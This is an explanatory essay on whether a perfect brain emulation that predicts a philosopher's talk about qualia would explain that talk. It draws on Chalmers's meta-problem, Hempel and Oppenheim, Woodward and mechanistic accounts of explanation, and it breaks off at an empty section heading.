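# Would a perfect predictive model of a person's speech about qualia explain why they talk about experience?

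## The thought experiment and its terms

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks, how a pain feels, or how mothballs smell. People talk about them all the time, and some people, mostly philosophers, say that qualia are especially hard to explain or that nothing physical could account for them. All of this talk is a physical process in which neurons fire, muscles move, and air vibrates. As far as anyone knows, neurons follow the same physics as everything else, so a good enough science of the brain could in principle predict everything a person will ever say about qualia, including the complaint that science leaves them out. Philosophers disagree about what such a prediction would explain.

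### Scanning the philosopher

Suppose a philosopher looks at a ripe tomato and says, "Nothing about my neurons tells you why red looks like this." Researchers have scanned her brain in whatever detail turns out to matter and used the scan to build a predictive model. A predictive model here is anything that takes in a person's situation and outputs what the person will say, however it works inside. It might be an emulation, which copies the brain's own causal steps, or a lookup table, which only stores a reply for every possible conversation. The researchers give the model her circumstances, including the light reaching her eyes, the question a colleague has just asked, and how badly she slept. They keep the output sealed until she has spoken, because if she read it she might deliberately say something else. The output matches what she said, and it keeps matching when they repeat the test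 in other conversations.

The scenario seems to have no single author, and parts of it appear in work spanning most of a century. In 1931 G. F. Stout, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attacked the doctrine that experience has no effect on the body. He argued that if the doctrine were true, nature would have run the same course had nobody ever experienced anything, and human bodies would still have built bridges, spoken in Parliament and gone on "arguing about materialism". He thought common sense would find this incredible. Moody (1994), in *Conversations with Zombies*, made the related point that however complete a functional account of human thinking is, it still makes sense to suppose that some creature fits the account and feels nothing.

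The closest early statement of the thought experiment is in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers notes that writing "nobody can reductively explain consciousness" is itself behaviour, so some account of firing neurons must explain why his fingers typed it. He adds that someone who knew enough about how minds are organised could predict that people would say things like "I feel conscious, in a way that no physical object could be". He credits the puzzle to the physicist Avshalom Elitzur, writing in 1989, and the psychologist Roger Shepard, writing in 1993. Elitzur concluded that consciousness must act on matter, while Shepard thought we might just have to get used to the puzzle. None of the three imagines scanning a person, and Chalmers's predictor uses general principles of cognitive design to predict only that such remarks are likely.

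In *Consciousness will slip through our fingers* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight imagines scanning a person's brain, simulating the physics of every neuron, and connecting the simulation to a robot with cameras for eyes and microphones for ears. Asked how it feels, the robot would insist that it is conscious, because the physics in the person's brain would make them say so and the same physics, simulated, drives the robot. The robot would say this whether or not it was conscious, so running the simulation doesn't settle whether it is. The thought experiment assumes that physics allows a living brain to be measured in as much detail as the simulation needs, which Dynomight acknowledges may be false. Nobody knows whether average firing rates across patches of cortex would be enough or whether the simulation would need the voltages and neurotransmitter concentrations along every branch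 of every neuron.

If the processes behind speech are deterministic, a perfect model outputs the exact words, in order, every time. Brains may be noisier than that, and a chance event in a synapse may sometimes change how the philosopher phrases something. In that case, the most any model could give is the right probabilities. If she would say the sentence about red seven times in ten in exactly the same circumstances, and change the subject the other three, a perfect model outputs 0.7 and 0.3. Researchers can't recreate those exact circumstances ten times to check this, so they would have to pool occasions and see whether she said the sentences assigned a probability of 0.7 about 70 per cent of the time. This is a weak test, because a crude model that tracked only how often she says each thing in general could pass it. The pooled figures can't establish that a model is perfect, because a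 perfect model must give the right probabilities for each situation.

What counts as perfect also depends on the range of cases the model must get right. A transcript of last year's seminars matches everything she said in them but predicts nothing. A model that matches every sentence she will ever say does far better, but could still be wrong about what she would have said if the tomato had been green. The most demanding standard covers conditions that nobody has observed and that may never occur, such as a stroke in her visual cortex, a drug no chemist has made yet, or an objection no colleague has thought of. Success on past cases cannot guarantee success under those conditions, because any number of models can fit the whole record and still make different predictions about her next answer.

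### What the model might explain

When the philosopher speaks, one might want to explain at least four things. The first is the sounds, a few seconds of vibrating air. The second is her disposition to say such things. She would have said much the same in French, in print, or on another day, and explaining the sounds she made on one occasion would not explain that disposition. The third is the belief her sentence expresses, that facts about neurons leave out something about red. An actor could make the same sounds without holding that belief. The fourth is the experience the belief seems to be about, the look of the tomato to her, which is what she means to point at with the word "this".

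Daniel Dennett's *Who's On First?* (2003) presents almost the same list as a set of nested sources: conscious experiences, beliefs about them, verbal judgments that express those beliefs, and utterances. Dennett was defending a method for studying consciousness from the outside, in which an investigator records a subject's utterances, interprets them as speech, and catalogues what she believes about her own experience, while staying neutral on whether those beliefs are true. He thought the data include the subject's beliefs about her experiences but not the experiences themselves. He argued that any experiences she doesn't believe she has are as inaccessible to her as to everyone else, and that if she believes in experiences she doesn't have, the belief is what needs explaining. He was responding to the philosopher Joseph Levine, who had insisted that a theory must account for the experiences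 themselves and not merely people's judgments about them.

The belief and the experience may not be fully separable. Chalmers suspected that experience partly makes up the content of some beliefs, so that what the philosopher believes about red depends in part on the red she experiences. If so, a full explanation of that belief has to include the experience. He therefore used the word "judgment" for what remains of a belief once you subtract any felt quality that goes with it. A judgment in this sense is a functional state that makes her answer yes when someone asks, guides her choices, and leads her to write papers. Brain science could explain judgments without first settling what experience is.

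### The hard problem and the problem about it

Qualia are particular qualities of experience, such as how a certain red looks or how a certain ache feels. Philosophers use "phenomenal consciousness" for having any experience at all, which means there is "something it is like" to be the subject. That phrase goes back to Thomas Nagel, and most people would say it applies to bats and cats but not to rocks.

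Chalmers's *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) divides the problem of explaining consciousness into easy problems and a hard problem. The easy problems include how a brain tells stimuli apart, combines information, focuses attention, deliberately controls behaviour, differs between sleep and waking, and reports on its own states. Chalmers called them easy because everyone knows what an answer would look like. Each is about a function, something the system does, and can be explained by finding the mechanism that performs it. He still expected the details to take a century or two to work out. The hard problem is why physical processes in the brain are accompanied by experience. He argued that finding another mechanism doesn't answer this question because it isn't about a function.

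Chalmers illustrates this claim by contrasting experience with genes. Biologists showed how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Someone who accepts this but complains that they haven't explained how DNA is a *gene* has misunderstood the word, since a gene is whatever stores and passes on this information. Chalmers says that someone makes no such mistake if they accept a full account of how the brain discriminates red, integrates it with everything else and reports it, but still ask why any of this comes with an experience of red. Those who reject the hard problem have to say either that this person has made the same mistake or that the question rests on some other error.

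The philosopher with the tomato agrees with Chalmers, and her agreement is a fact about her behaviour. More than twenty years later, Chalmers's *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018) studies facts of this kind directly. The meta-problem is the question of why people think and say that there is a hard problem. Chalmers calls anything a person says about their own experience, such as "I am in pain", a phenomenal report. A problem report is a phenomenal report saying that consciousness is especially hard to explain, or seems not to be physical. "I'm seeing something red" would be a phenomenal report but not a problem report. The sentence about neurons is a problem report, and the meta-problem proper is about sentences of that kind.

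Chalmers says that what he calls problem intuitions underlie the reports. These are dispositions to say and judge such things, and he sorts the central ones by content. The philosopher's intuition is explanatory, because she thinks there is a gap between the physical story and the look of red. Others are metaphysical (consciousness isn't physical), concern knowledge (a scientist who had lived in a black-and-white room would learn something on first seeing red), or concern what is possible (there could be zombies). A zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a person that behaves identically but has no experience. The philosopher's zombie twin would look at the tomato and say the same sentence, for the same neural reasons.

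We don't yet know how many people share these intuitions, and Chalmers could find little research on the central ones. He cites a 2018 study by Gottlieb and Lombrozo, whose subjects judged phenomena tied to subjective experience relatively hard for science to explain. He also cites a survey of professional philosophers in which 56 per cent endorsed physicalism about the mind and 27 per cent rejected it, though those who endorsed it may still have the intuitions but think them mistaken. He wants a full solution to explain why the intuitions are common, if they are, and why some people reject them. He would also like an account of how brains that produce them came to exist, and whether producing them was ever useful. The scan doesn't supply all of this, because a model of one philosopher's brain could predict every word she says without explaining why a colleague sees nothing puzzling about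 the tomato, or why brains like hers evolved.

Chalmers says the meta-problem is, strictly speaking, one of the easy problems. Problem reports are behaviour, so if physical and functional accounts can explain all human behaviour, they can explain these reports by identifying the mechanism that generates them. Which mechanism that might be is much less settled. The label "easy" also depends on the assumption that physics can explain everything we say, which someone who thinks a non-physical mind moves the body will not accept.

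Chalmers requires a solution to the meta-problem to be topic-neutral, meaning that it never mentions consciousness or any equivalent notion, such as qualia, awareness or subjectivity. It can instead refer to neurons, computation, evolutionary history or the way the brain represents its own states. This rules out the answer that people say consciousness is puzzling because it is puzzling and they have noticed. Chalmers allows that this would be a reasonable thing to say in some settings. But it assumes that consciousness exists and has the puzzling features, so anyone who relies on it has to explain consciousness in order to explain the talk, which brings back the hard problem. He makes an exception for people who think no topic-neutral explanation exists, who may explain why it is impossible instead.

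The judgment being explained must also be described in topic-neutral terms. "She believes that neurons leave out the look of red" mentions a quale, so Chalmers asks only for an explanation of a less specific judgment, roughly that she has special first-person knowledge of some X that is hard to explain in physical terms. A zombie could perhaps make that judgment. A topic-neutral account does not have to explain what makes X, in her case, the actual look of red.

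Consciousness could still do something even if an explanation of behaviour leaves it out. Chalmers points out that one can explain a person's behaviour as a computation without mentioning neurons, though neurons still produce the behaviour by carrying out the computation. Experience might have the same relation to the topic-neutral explanation that neurons have to the computational one. Or it might not, and the fact that the explanation works without experience might be a reason to doubt that experience exists.

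People disagree about what it takes to explain the speech and whether anything is left to explain afterwards. Some hold that predicting the speech is explaining it, so once the model stops making mistakes, no question remains about why the philosopher said what she said. Others want to know how the speech is produced. Nate, a commenter on Jemist's post *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness*, said an explanation would need to be an algorithm that one can inspect and that outputs our claims about qualia for the same cognitive reasons that lead us to make them. Illusionists, who think that experience as philosophers describe it only seems to exist, say that explaining the speech and the beliefs behind it leaves nothing else to explain. Chalmers and many others say that experience is real and would still need explaining after science had accounted for everything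 people say about it.

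## The view that predicting the speech is explaining it

When the researchers open the sealed output and find the philosopher's sentence about red, one natural reaction is to think they have already explained why she said it. If someone still asks why she said it, it isn't obvious what is left to explain. The most influential twentieth-century account of scientific explanation supports this reaction.

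The account comes from Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which opens with the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the heat reaches the glass tube first and expands it. Once the heat reaches the mercury, it rises quickly, because mercury expands much more than glass. Hempel and Oppenheim treated this explanation as an argument. Its premises describe particular conditions (a glass tube partly full of mercury, in hot water) and general laws (how glass and mercury respond to heat), and its conclusion is that the mercury drops and then rises.

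Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for such an argument. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the premises must include at least one general law that the argument needs, the premises must be testable, and they must be true. These requirements are the same for explanation and prediction. We call the argument an explanation if the mercury has already moved and a prediction if it hasn't. They added that an explanation isn't fully adequate unless someone who had it early enough could have used it to predict the event.

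### Deriving the sentence

For the philosopher's sentence, the argument would run as follows:

- Condition 1: At noon, her brain and body are in the state that the scan recorded.
- Condition 2: Over the next ten seconds, light from the tomato reaches her eyes and a colleague's question reaches her ears, in a pattern the researchers have specified.
- Law 1: A neuron in a given state, with given inputs, changes in a certain way over the next millisecond.
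- Law 2: Signals from motor neurons move the muscles of the chest, throat and mouth in certain ways, and these movements make certain sounds.
- Conclusion: During those ten seconds she says, "Nothing about my neurons tells you why red looks like this."

Law 1 amounts to a rule s(t+1) = F(s(t), i(t)), where s(t) is the state of her brain at millisecond t and i(t) is the input at that moment. The researchers start with the scan, s(0), and apply F ten thousand times. Law 2 then turns the signals to her muscles into sounds. Nobody could do this by hand, but an emulation does it whenever it runs, and the four requirements don't limit how long an argument can be.

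Hempel and Oppenheim expected people to object that human behaviour doesn't fit this pattern. One objection is that what someone says depends on their whole history, which no one else shares. They replied that the behaviour of magnets and strained metal also depends on their history, and physicists have found laws for both. Another objection is that we explain actions by motives, which seem to involve a future goal. They answered that the desire and the belief behind an action both exist before it, so they can be included among the conditions that explain it. We could therefore explain the philosopher's remark by saying that she believes neurons leave something out and wants to correct a colleague who thinks otherwise. This explanation would be much shorter than the derivation from the scan, but it would not yield her exact words.

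The researchers can't derive anything about her experience from the laws above. To conclude "she is experiencing red", they would need another law connecting brain states with experiences. Hempel and Oppenheim would not have found this mysterious. They held that when people call the mind "emergent", the most they can mean is that present theories don't allow anyone to deduce certain facts about it from facts about cells or atoms, though a later theory might.

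Their requirements also exclude some perfect predictors. A model whose errors happen to cancel out could predict every word correctly, but its premises would be false. A lookup table's entries, such as "in conversation 4,071 she mentions her neurons", could all be true, but they don't seem to be laws. Hempel and Oppenheim illustrated this problem with a basket that contains only red apples. "Every apple in this basket is red" is true, but it can't explain why a particular apple from the basket is red, because it isn't a law.

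If her brain is noisy, nobody can deduce her exact words. Hempel later allowed explanations that give an event a high probability without guaranteeing it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes. If the model gave the sentence about red a probability of 0.7, as in the earlier example, Hempel's account offers some explanation when she says it, but none when she changes the subject instead. The philosopher Wesley Salmon disagreed. He argued that if the process really is random, we understand the unlikely outcome as well as the likely one, because no further fact determines which occurs. One could also say that the model explains only why the probability is 0.7, which follows from the premises.

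This account does not by itself imply that predicting the speech explains it. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), distinguishes the idea that every explanation could have been a prediction from the idea that every prediction could serve as an explanation. Anyone who thinks the scan's success is enough to explain why the philosopher spoke needs the second idea, which Hempel regarded as an open question by 1965. Salmon doubted it. If he has tried many figs from a tree and found them all tasteless, he can predict that the next one will be tasteless too, without using any law or knowing why the figs are like that.

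### Answering what-if questions

A more recent theory of explanation gives the defender a better argument. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) holds that we explain something by showing what it depends on, which we do by answering questions about how it would have been if other things had been different. He calls such answers "not just necessary but also sufficient" for a successful explanation.

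Woodward illustrates this with the electric field around a long straight wire. Its strength is E = λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per metre, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The formula gives the field's strength, but it also shows that doubling the charge would double the field and doubling the distance would halve it. We can also work out from Coulomb's law, which underlies the formula, what would happen if someone bent the wire into a loop, and that replacing copper with iron would make no difference.

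An accurate emulation could answer questions like these about the philosopher. Researchers could delete part of her emulated visual cortex and see whether she still complains about neurons. They could show her a green tomato, or have the colleague agree with her. Woodward doesn't require that anyone could make the change in the real person, so it doesn't matter that most of these experiments would be unethical to perform on her. Testing the effects of a different childhood would be harder, because a scan of her adult brain reflects only the childhood she had. The researchers would need a scan of her as a small child and a model of how brains develop.

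Woodward requires that an intervention on one thing, made to test whether it affects a second, influence the second only through the first. Suppose a drug silences a colour area in the philosopher's brain and also makes her drowsy. If she then says nothing about red, we can't tell whether the colour area mattered, because the drowsiness may have kept her quiet. In the emulation, the researchers can silence that area without directly changing anything else.

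He also requires that the relationship used in an explanation still hold under at least some interventions, though it needn't be a law of nature. Suppose the philosopher has made her remark only on Tuesdays, because her seminar meets then. The rule "She says it on Tuesdays" fits the whole record, but it would fail if someone moved the seminar to Thursday. A rule about how her brain responds to a certain question might still hold after the move, even if it applied to nobody else.

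Woodward's 1997 paper deals only with explaining general facts, such as regularities and averages, though he thought his account could extend to single events. His argument therefore applies more directly to the philosopher's disposition to say such things than to the sounds she made on one afternoon.

### Prediction in place of mechanism

In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) proposes that neuroscientists build predictive models of whole animals without first working out the mechanisms. These emulators would be trained only to predict brain activity and behaviour, using simultaneous recordings of both. They need not copy the brain neuron by neuron, as a stricter emulation might. One neural network would learn how the recorded activity changes over time, a second would turn that activity into behaviour, and a third would turn it into states of consciousness that the subject could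 report. Mitelut expects accuracy to improve with more data and finer recordings. He estimates that recording just over a dozen rodents continuously for two years could give about as much training data as GPT-4 had.

Mitelut's claims about experience are much bolder than anything in Hempel and Oppenheim or Woodward. He thinks a precise enough emulator would probably have conscious states itself, even if its builders didn't know how brains produce them. He mainly bases this on a conjecture that behaviour and conscious states depend on which neural states occur, and not on what caused them. As evidence he cites operations on awake patients, in which surgeons produced emotions, visual images and even a desire to act by stimulating the brain with electrodes. The patients had these states despite their unusual cause.

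That evidence comes from surgeons stimulating living brains, and it doesn't show that a computer predicting the same activity would also feel something. Mitelut adds an axiom that no empirical test can distinguish the behaviour or conscious states of an ideal emulator from those of the animal it models. Even if this is true, the lack of a test doesn't show that there is no difference. He ran no experiments, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how detailed an emulation would have to be before consciousness appeared.

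The part of his proposal more useful for asking why the philosopher speaks as she does is that we could reproduce her speech before understanding it. This treats prediction as a substitute for explanation. *Lost in translation*, a paper on cognitive neuroscience, similarly argues that the brain is so complex that its science should resemble weather forecasting more than clockmaking, and that people outside the field would gladly exchange defective understanding for effective prediction. A doctor treating the philosopher after a stroke might well agree, but someone can prefer good predictions to bad explanations without thinking that the predictions explain anything.

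### Flagpoles and barometers

The best-known objection to Hempel and Oppenheim's account is an example by the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A flagpole stands on level ground in sunlight. We can calculate the length of its shadow, s = h/tan θ, from its height h and the sun's angle θ above the horizon, and this seems to explain why the shadow is that long. But we can use the same law to calculate the height from the shadow, h = s tan θ. If the sun is at 45 degrees and the shadow is ten metres long, the pole must be ten metres tall. That calculation meets all four requirements just as well, yet nobody thinks the pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow. Salmon describes a similar case in which a falling barometer reading predicts a storm without explaining it, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both.

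Suppose that half a second before the philosopher says anything about neurons, her left hand always rises slightly, because the brain activity that starts the sentence also moves the hand. We could then predict the remark every time with a camera pointed at her hand, but the hand movement wouldn't explain the remark, just as a barometer reading can predict a storm without explaining it.

A defender can reply that an explanation must run from causes to effects, as the derivation from the scan does. Her brain state at noon helps cause the words that follow, just as the pole causes the shadow. We can check the direction with Woodward's interventions. Moving a barometer's needle won't bring on a storm, and holding the philosopher's hand down won't stop her talking. But if the researchers silence the brain activity that started the sentence, she won't say it. This is a good reply, but it gives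 up the claim that any successful prediction explains, because the camera also predicted the remark as long as no one held her hand down.

### Premises that make no difference

Another problem is that a prediction can include irrelevant facts and still succeed, because adding a true premise to a valid argument never makes it invalid. In a standard example, someone casts a spell on some table salt, and the salt dissolves in water. All salt under such a spell dissolves in water, so the prediction is correct, but an explanation that cites the spell is wrong about why the salt dissolved. Similarly, a man who takes his wife's birth-control pills will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

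This is a serious problem for a brain scan, which may include billions of facts that have nothing to do with the philosopher's sentence. The scan covers the neurons that curl her toes as well as the ones that move her tongue. The match between the output and her words doesn't show which facts mattered.

The defender can answer that researchers can test which details matter by changing one thing in the emulation, running it again and comparing the words. If freezing the toe neurons doesn't change the words, they can leave those neurons out of the explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes a related procedure by the philosopher Michael Strevens, who starts with a complete physical account of an event and removes or weakens every premise the conclusion doesn't need. What is left depends on how precisely we describe the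 event. Explaining why a window broke takes far less detail than explaining the exact pattern of the cracks, and explaining why the philosopher said *something* about neurons and red should take less than explaining her exact words.

In practice this could be slow and sometimes misleading. If two groups of neurons could each produce the sentence alone, removing either one would change nothing, and an experimenter who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Researchers would have to test combinations, but the human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, which make about 3.7 billion trillion pairs, so they would need some idea of where to look.

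### A model as hard to understand as the person

Researchers might have a perfect emulation and still be unable to follow what is happening inside it. This problem is known as Bonini's paradox, after the Stanford business professor Charles Bonini. As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it also becomes harder to understand. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a paper on how to interpret the performance of AI systems, quotes an older version of the point, Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1945 remark that the best material model of a cat is "another, or preferably the same, cat".

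Even a model of a system much smaller than a person can reproduce behaviour without making clear how it arises. *Neurobiological reduction*, a paper on explaining behaviour through cells, describes a model of a small circuit in crustaceans, perhaps the best understood of all neural circuits. Greenberg and Manor, who built the model, found that a certain potassium current and a short-term weakening of synapses had to act together to produce the circuit's normal rhythm. But the model had almost fifty coupled differential equations, and they couldn't work out from it how the two produced the rhythm, so they went back to a simpler model.

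Hempel and Oppenheim would reply that this confuses an explanation with the feeling of understanding. Relativity explains things that are more familiar to most people than the theory itself. They also thought that a feeling of understanding proves little. If a town's morale collapses after heavy bombing, we can easily imagine why, but we could just as easily have imagined why its people became defiant. On their view, the derivation from the scan could be a complete explanation of the philosopher's sentence even if no human could follow it.

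Someone who asked why she said it might find this unsatisfying, but the defender can also reply that an emulation is much easier to study than a person. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a neural network model of the brain is useful even if we don't yet understand it, because we can experiment on it freely. This answers the complaint that such a model just replaces one black box with another. The paper also argues that a network's workings should have a description shorter than a list of all its connections and activity, though it doesn't claim that anyone will find that description satisfying.

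Lillicrap and Kording are less hopeful. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), they argue that a model compact enough for one person to explain to another can't also perform tasks that draw on a world too complicated to summarise. They think we can still hope to understand how learning and development set up the brain. If they are right, nobody will find a short model that predicts everything the philosopher will say, since her conversation draws on every book she has read. There might still be a short account of why she says that a description of neurons leaves out what red looks like, because people who have read quite different books say much the same thing.

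### The version that survives

The camera example shows that a model can be right every time without explaining the speech. A model that meets the strictest standard of perfection is also right about changes nobody has made. It has a much better claim to explain the speech, because it contains the answers to all of Woodward's what-if questions. Taken literally, his condition might count even a lookup table with an entry for every possible brain injury as an explanation, though Hempel and Oppenheim would object that the table contains no laws.

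The most defensible version of this view is that an emulation can explain why she talks as she does once people have used it to find out what her words depend on. Suppose the researchers find that she stops making the remark when they silence a circuit that tracks what she is attending to, though she can still name the colour of a tomato and argue about other subjects. They would then know something about why she makes the remark that they did not know when the output first matched. They wouldn't need to describe every neuron in the circuit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Woodward's more recent point that fine details can become irrelevant once we know the right broader facts, much as we can often use the temperature and pressure of a gas in place of the movements of its molecules.

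People who want a mechanistic explanation would still ask how the circuit works and how the rest of her brain turns the circuit's activity into a sentence about red.

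## The view that an explanation must show how the speech is produced

Researchers who run an emulation of the philosopher without understanding how it works can predict her speech, but many neuroscientists and philosophers of science would say that these researchers can't yet explain it. To explain her remark about red, the researchers would have to know which parts of her brain were involved, what each part did, and how this led to those words rather than others.

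### The same claims for the same reasons

A strict version of this view came out of an argument on the forum LessWrong about whether chickens can suffer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the forum, had tweeted that neither chickens nor GPT-3, an early language model, were sentient. In *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness*, Jemist complained that Yudkowsky treated self-modelling, one of many odd things brains do, as the source of consciousness without showing why. A commenter called Nate, who appears to be Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, replied. Bensinger (2021), in *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, credits Soares with the first reply, and the later ones continue in the same voice. Soares presents much of this as a guess at what Yudkowsky would say, so it isn't always clear which of them holds the view.

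Soares suggests asking what causes people to talk about consciousness before asking what consciousness is. Even if "qualia" turns out to be a label for our own confusion, the talk is a physical event that needs explaining. He would write down everything people say about consciousness, from philosophers' arguments to schoolchildren wondering whether their friends see green the way they do, and then work out what a mind must be doing to produce such talk. We might then keep the word "qualia" with a changed meaning, as physicists did with "heat".

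The result would be an algorithm that claims to have qualia for the same cognitive reasons that people do. Anyone inspecting it should be able to see that, with a certain extra module and starting conditions, it would output the Chinese Room argument for the same reasons the philosopher John Searle invented it. In that argument, someone who knows no Chinese writes sensible replies in Chinese by following rules, and Searle concludes that following a program isn't enough for understanding. With different starting conditions, the algorithm should output the Mary's Room argument, which is about the scientist in the black-and-white room. She already knows every physical fact about colour vision, so if she learns something when she first sees red, those facts left something out.

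An emulation of Searle's brain would also output the Chinese Room argument, presumably for his reasons, since it copies the causes of what he says. But nobody could foresee the argument by reading billions of neuron states, so the emulation alone doesn't meet Soares's standard. A lookup table falls further short, because it would output the argument without any of Searle's reasoning.

Another commenter asked why the standard should involve talk, since an animal might be conscious and never claim to be. Soares replied that he didn't require a conscious being to make such claims. But he would distrust anyone who said they had a conscious algorithm and couldn't show how to extend it to produce the things people say about consciousness.

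He also warns against hiding the whole problem in one step. An account in which a sensor inside the mind has feelings about a picture painted in the head makes no progress, because the sensor has the feelings we wanted to explain. The explanation "She says it because her introspection detects the redness" has the same fault.

### Looking inside the watch

Soares compares understanding such an algorithm to understanding a watch. If you study the gears until you see how they turn one another and move the hands, you can be confident that you know how the watch works. He imagines fellow tribe members who don't understand gears objecting that there are many theories, including sunlight and the whims of spirits. You can answer that there are gears behind the back plate, that a certain arrangement of gears would move the hands exactly as we observe, and that the gears you can see fit this arrangement.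 You haven't taken the whole watch apart, but Soares thinks you have seen enough to be fairly confident.

An algorithm could produce the philosopher's sentence for reasons that anyone can follow, and could resemble her brain in the places where we have looked, while her brain still produces the sentence in some other way. Similarly, someone who knew only clockwork might open a quartz watch with hands, see the gears, and conclude that a spring was driving them, when in fact a battery supplies the power and a vibrating crystal keeps the time. They would discover the mistake if they removed the battery.

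Soares says Yudkowsky has a list of components for his own theory, but Yudkowsky hasn't published it, so nobody can check whether the theory meets the standard. One commenter found it hard to believe that Yudkowsky had a working theory that differed in important ways from existing ones and had decided it wasn't worth writing up. Jemist gave the theory about a 15 per cent chance of being right. Someone can doubt the theory for these reasons and still agree with Soares about what a good explanation would look like.

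### Parts that correspond to real parts

Philosophers of science with no special interest in consciousness had already worked out a similar view. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, also uses the barometer to show that predicting isn't explaining, but adds that a model can describe a mechanism that would work but isn't the one actually used. For example, you can multiply numbers by sliding two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver calls a model "how-possibly" if it describes a mechanism that could produce the behaviour, and "how-actually" if it describes the mechanism that does.

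His main example is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. When a neuron fires, its membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through, and the voltage across the membrane rises sharply and falls again. Hodgkin and Huxley gave the total current as:

I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which has capacitance C. The other terms are the currents carried by potassium, by sodium, and by other ions that leak through. V is how far the voltage has moved from its resting value, and V_K, V_Na and V_l are the values of V at which the corresponding currents stop. Each G is the largest conductance the membrane can have for the corresponding ions. n, m and h vary between 0 and 1 and determine how much of that conductance is available at a given moment. If m is 0.9 and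 h is 0.5, for example, the sodium conductance is 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 36 per cent of its maximum.

The model correctly predicts the shape of the impulse, its speed, the threshold for firing and much else. But Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that it only described how the membrane's permeability changed over time. They chose n⁴ and m³h because these fitted the measurements. One could read m³h as the probability that three particles in the membrane are in place and a fourth isn't blocking the way, and they had tentatively imagined something like this. But they said the model's success was no evidence for the idea, and that very different equations would probably have predicted the impulse just as well. Craver quotes a later neuroscientist, Michael Mauk, who remarked that lookup tables could have described the conductances. The explanation came when Bertil Hille and others showed how proteins in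 the membrane form channels that open and close.

An emulation of the philosopher might well use equations like these for each of her neurons. It could then model every neuron accurately even if its builders didn't know why a neuron's membrane behaves as it does. Their ignorance probably wouldn't matter much to someone asking about her remark, because the shape of a channel protein explains very little about why she thinks neurons leave something out. It would matter more if the builders didn't know how groups of neurons work together when she thinks about red.

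Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this idea into a requirement. On their account, a model in neuroscience explains something only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisation in the mechanism responsible, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. One of their examples is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model, which covers people wagging both index fingers in parallel and gradually speeding up. At some point the fingers involuntarily switch to moving in mirror image. The model predicts the switch from an equation for the timing difference between the fingers. Kaplan and Craver think it describes the switch but doesn't explain it, because nothing in the equation corresponds to a part of the nervous system.

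A neuron-by-neuron emulation meets their requirement, since each simulated neuron corresponds to a real one. In *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, Ross (2014) disputes their claim that every explanation in neuroscience appeals to mechanisms. Ross also reads them as holding that a model explains more as it includes more detail about the mechanism. By that standard, the emulation would be the best explanation yet of a person's speech, even if nobody could follow it. Soares would disagree, because he wants a reader to be able to see why the words come out.

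Craver also warns that scientists often cover gaps in an account with words such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which is much like hiding the problem in one step. He calls these filler terms and thinks they are harmless as long as everyone remembers that the details are missing. Someone who says that the philosopher's brain "represents red as non-physical" has named a job that some part of her brain might do, but still has to explain how that part does it.

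### What a description of neurons leaves unsaid

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information, using a cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the register does and why. It adds prices, because a customer should pay the same total whatever order the items come in. The algorithmic level covers how it adds, perhaps by starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The implementation level covers the toothed wheels or transistors that carry out those steps. A complete wiring diagram describes the implementation but not what the machine computes. Someone might be able to work out from the diagram that the machine adds, but this can be hard even with every part in view, as researchers found when they tried the usual methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor.

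An emulation of the philosopher copies her at the implementation level. Suppose, for illustration, that her visual system compares the light from the tomato with the light around it and sends the rest of the brain a brief signal. The signal encodes where the colour lies among other colours, nearer to orange than to green, but not how the visual system computed this. When she wonders what red has to do with neurons, her reasoning and speech draw on the signal, which contains nothing about neurons, so she concludes that facts about neurons leave red out. That would be an algorithmic account, and programmers have already written a small program that outputs the judgment that colours are ineffable. A computational account might add that the arrangement lets her recognise ripe fruit quickly without keeping track of her own neurons.

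None of this is written down in the emulation. If it is true, researchers could confirm it by experimenting on the emulation, but they would first have to think of it.

Several philosophers think that higher-level accounts can explain without help from neuroscience. Frances Egan argues that we can sometimes explain an ability by identifying the mathematical function a system computes and showing why computing it amounts to having the ability in the system's normal surroundings. She thinks this can work even when nobody knows the neural mechanism. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that psychological models of how people recognise and categorise objects can be good explanations without being mechanistic. *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* argues that a psychological model can be complete even if nobody has matched it to the brain.

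If they are right, psychologists might discover without scanning the philosopher why she thinks neurons leave out red, for instance by studying what people can and can't say about the colours they see. This is close to what Soares wants, since he asks for a cognitive algorithm rather than neurons. But he also wants the visible parts to match, and a scan would be a good way to tell whether her brain uses the algorithm the psychologists found.

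### Which causes are reasons

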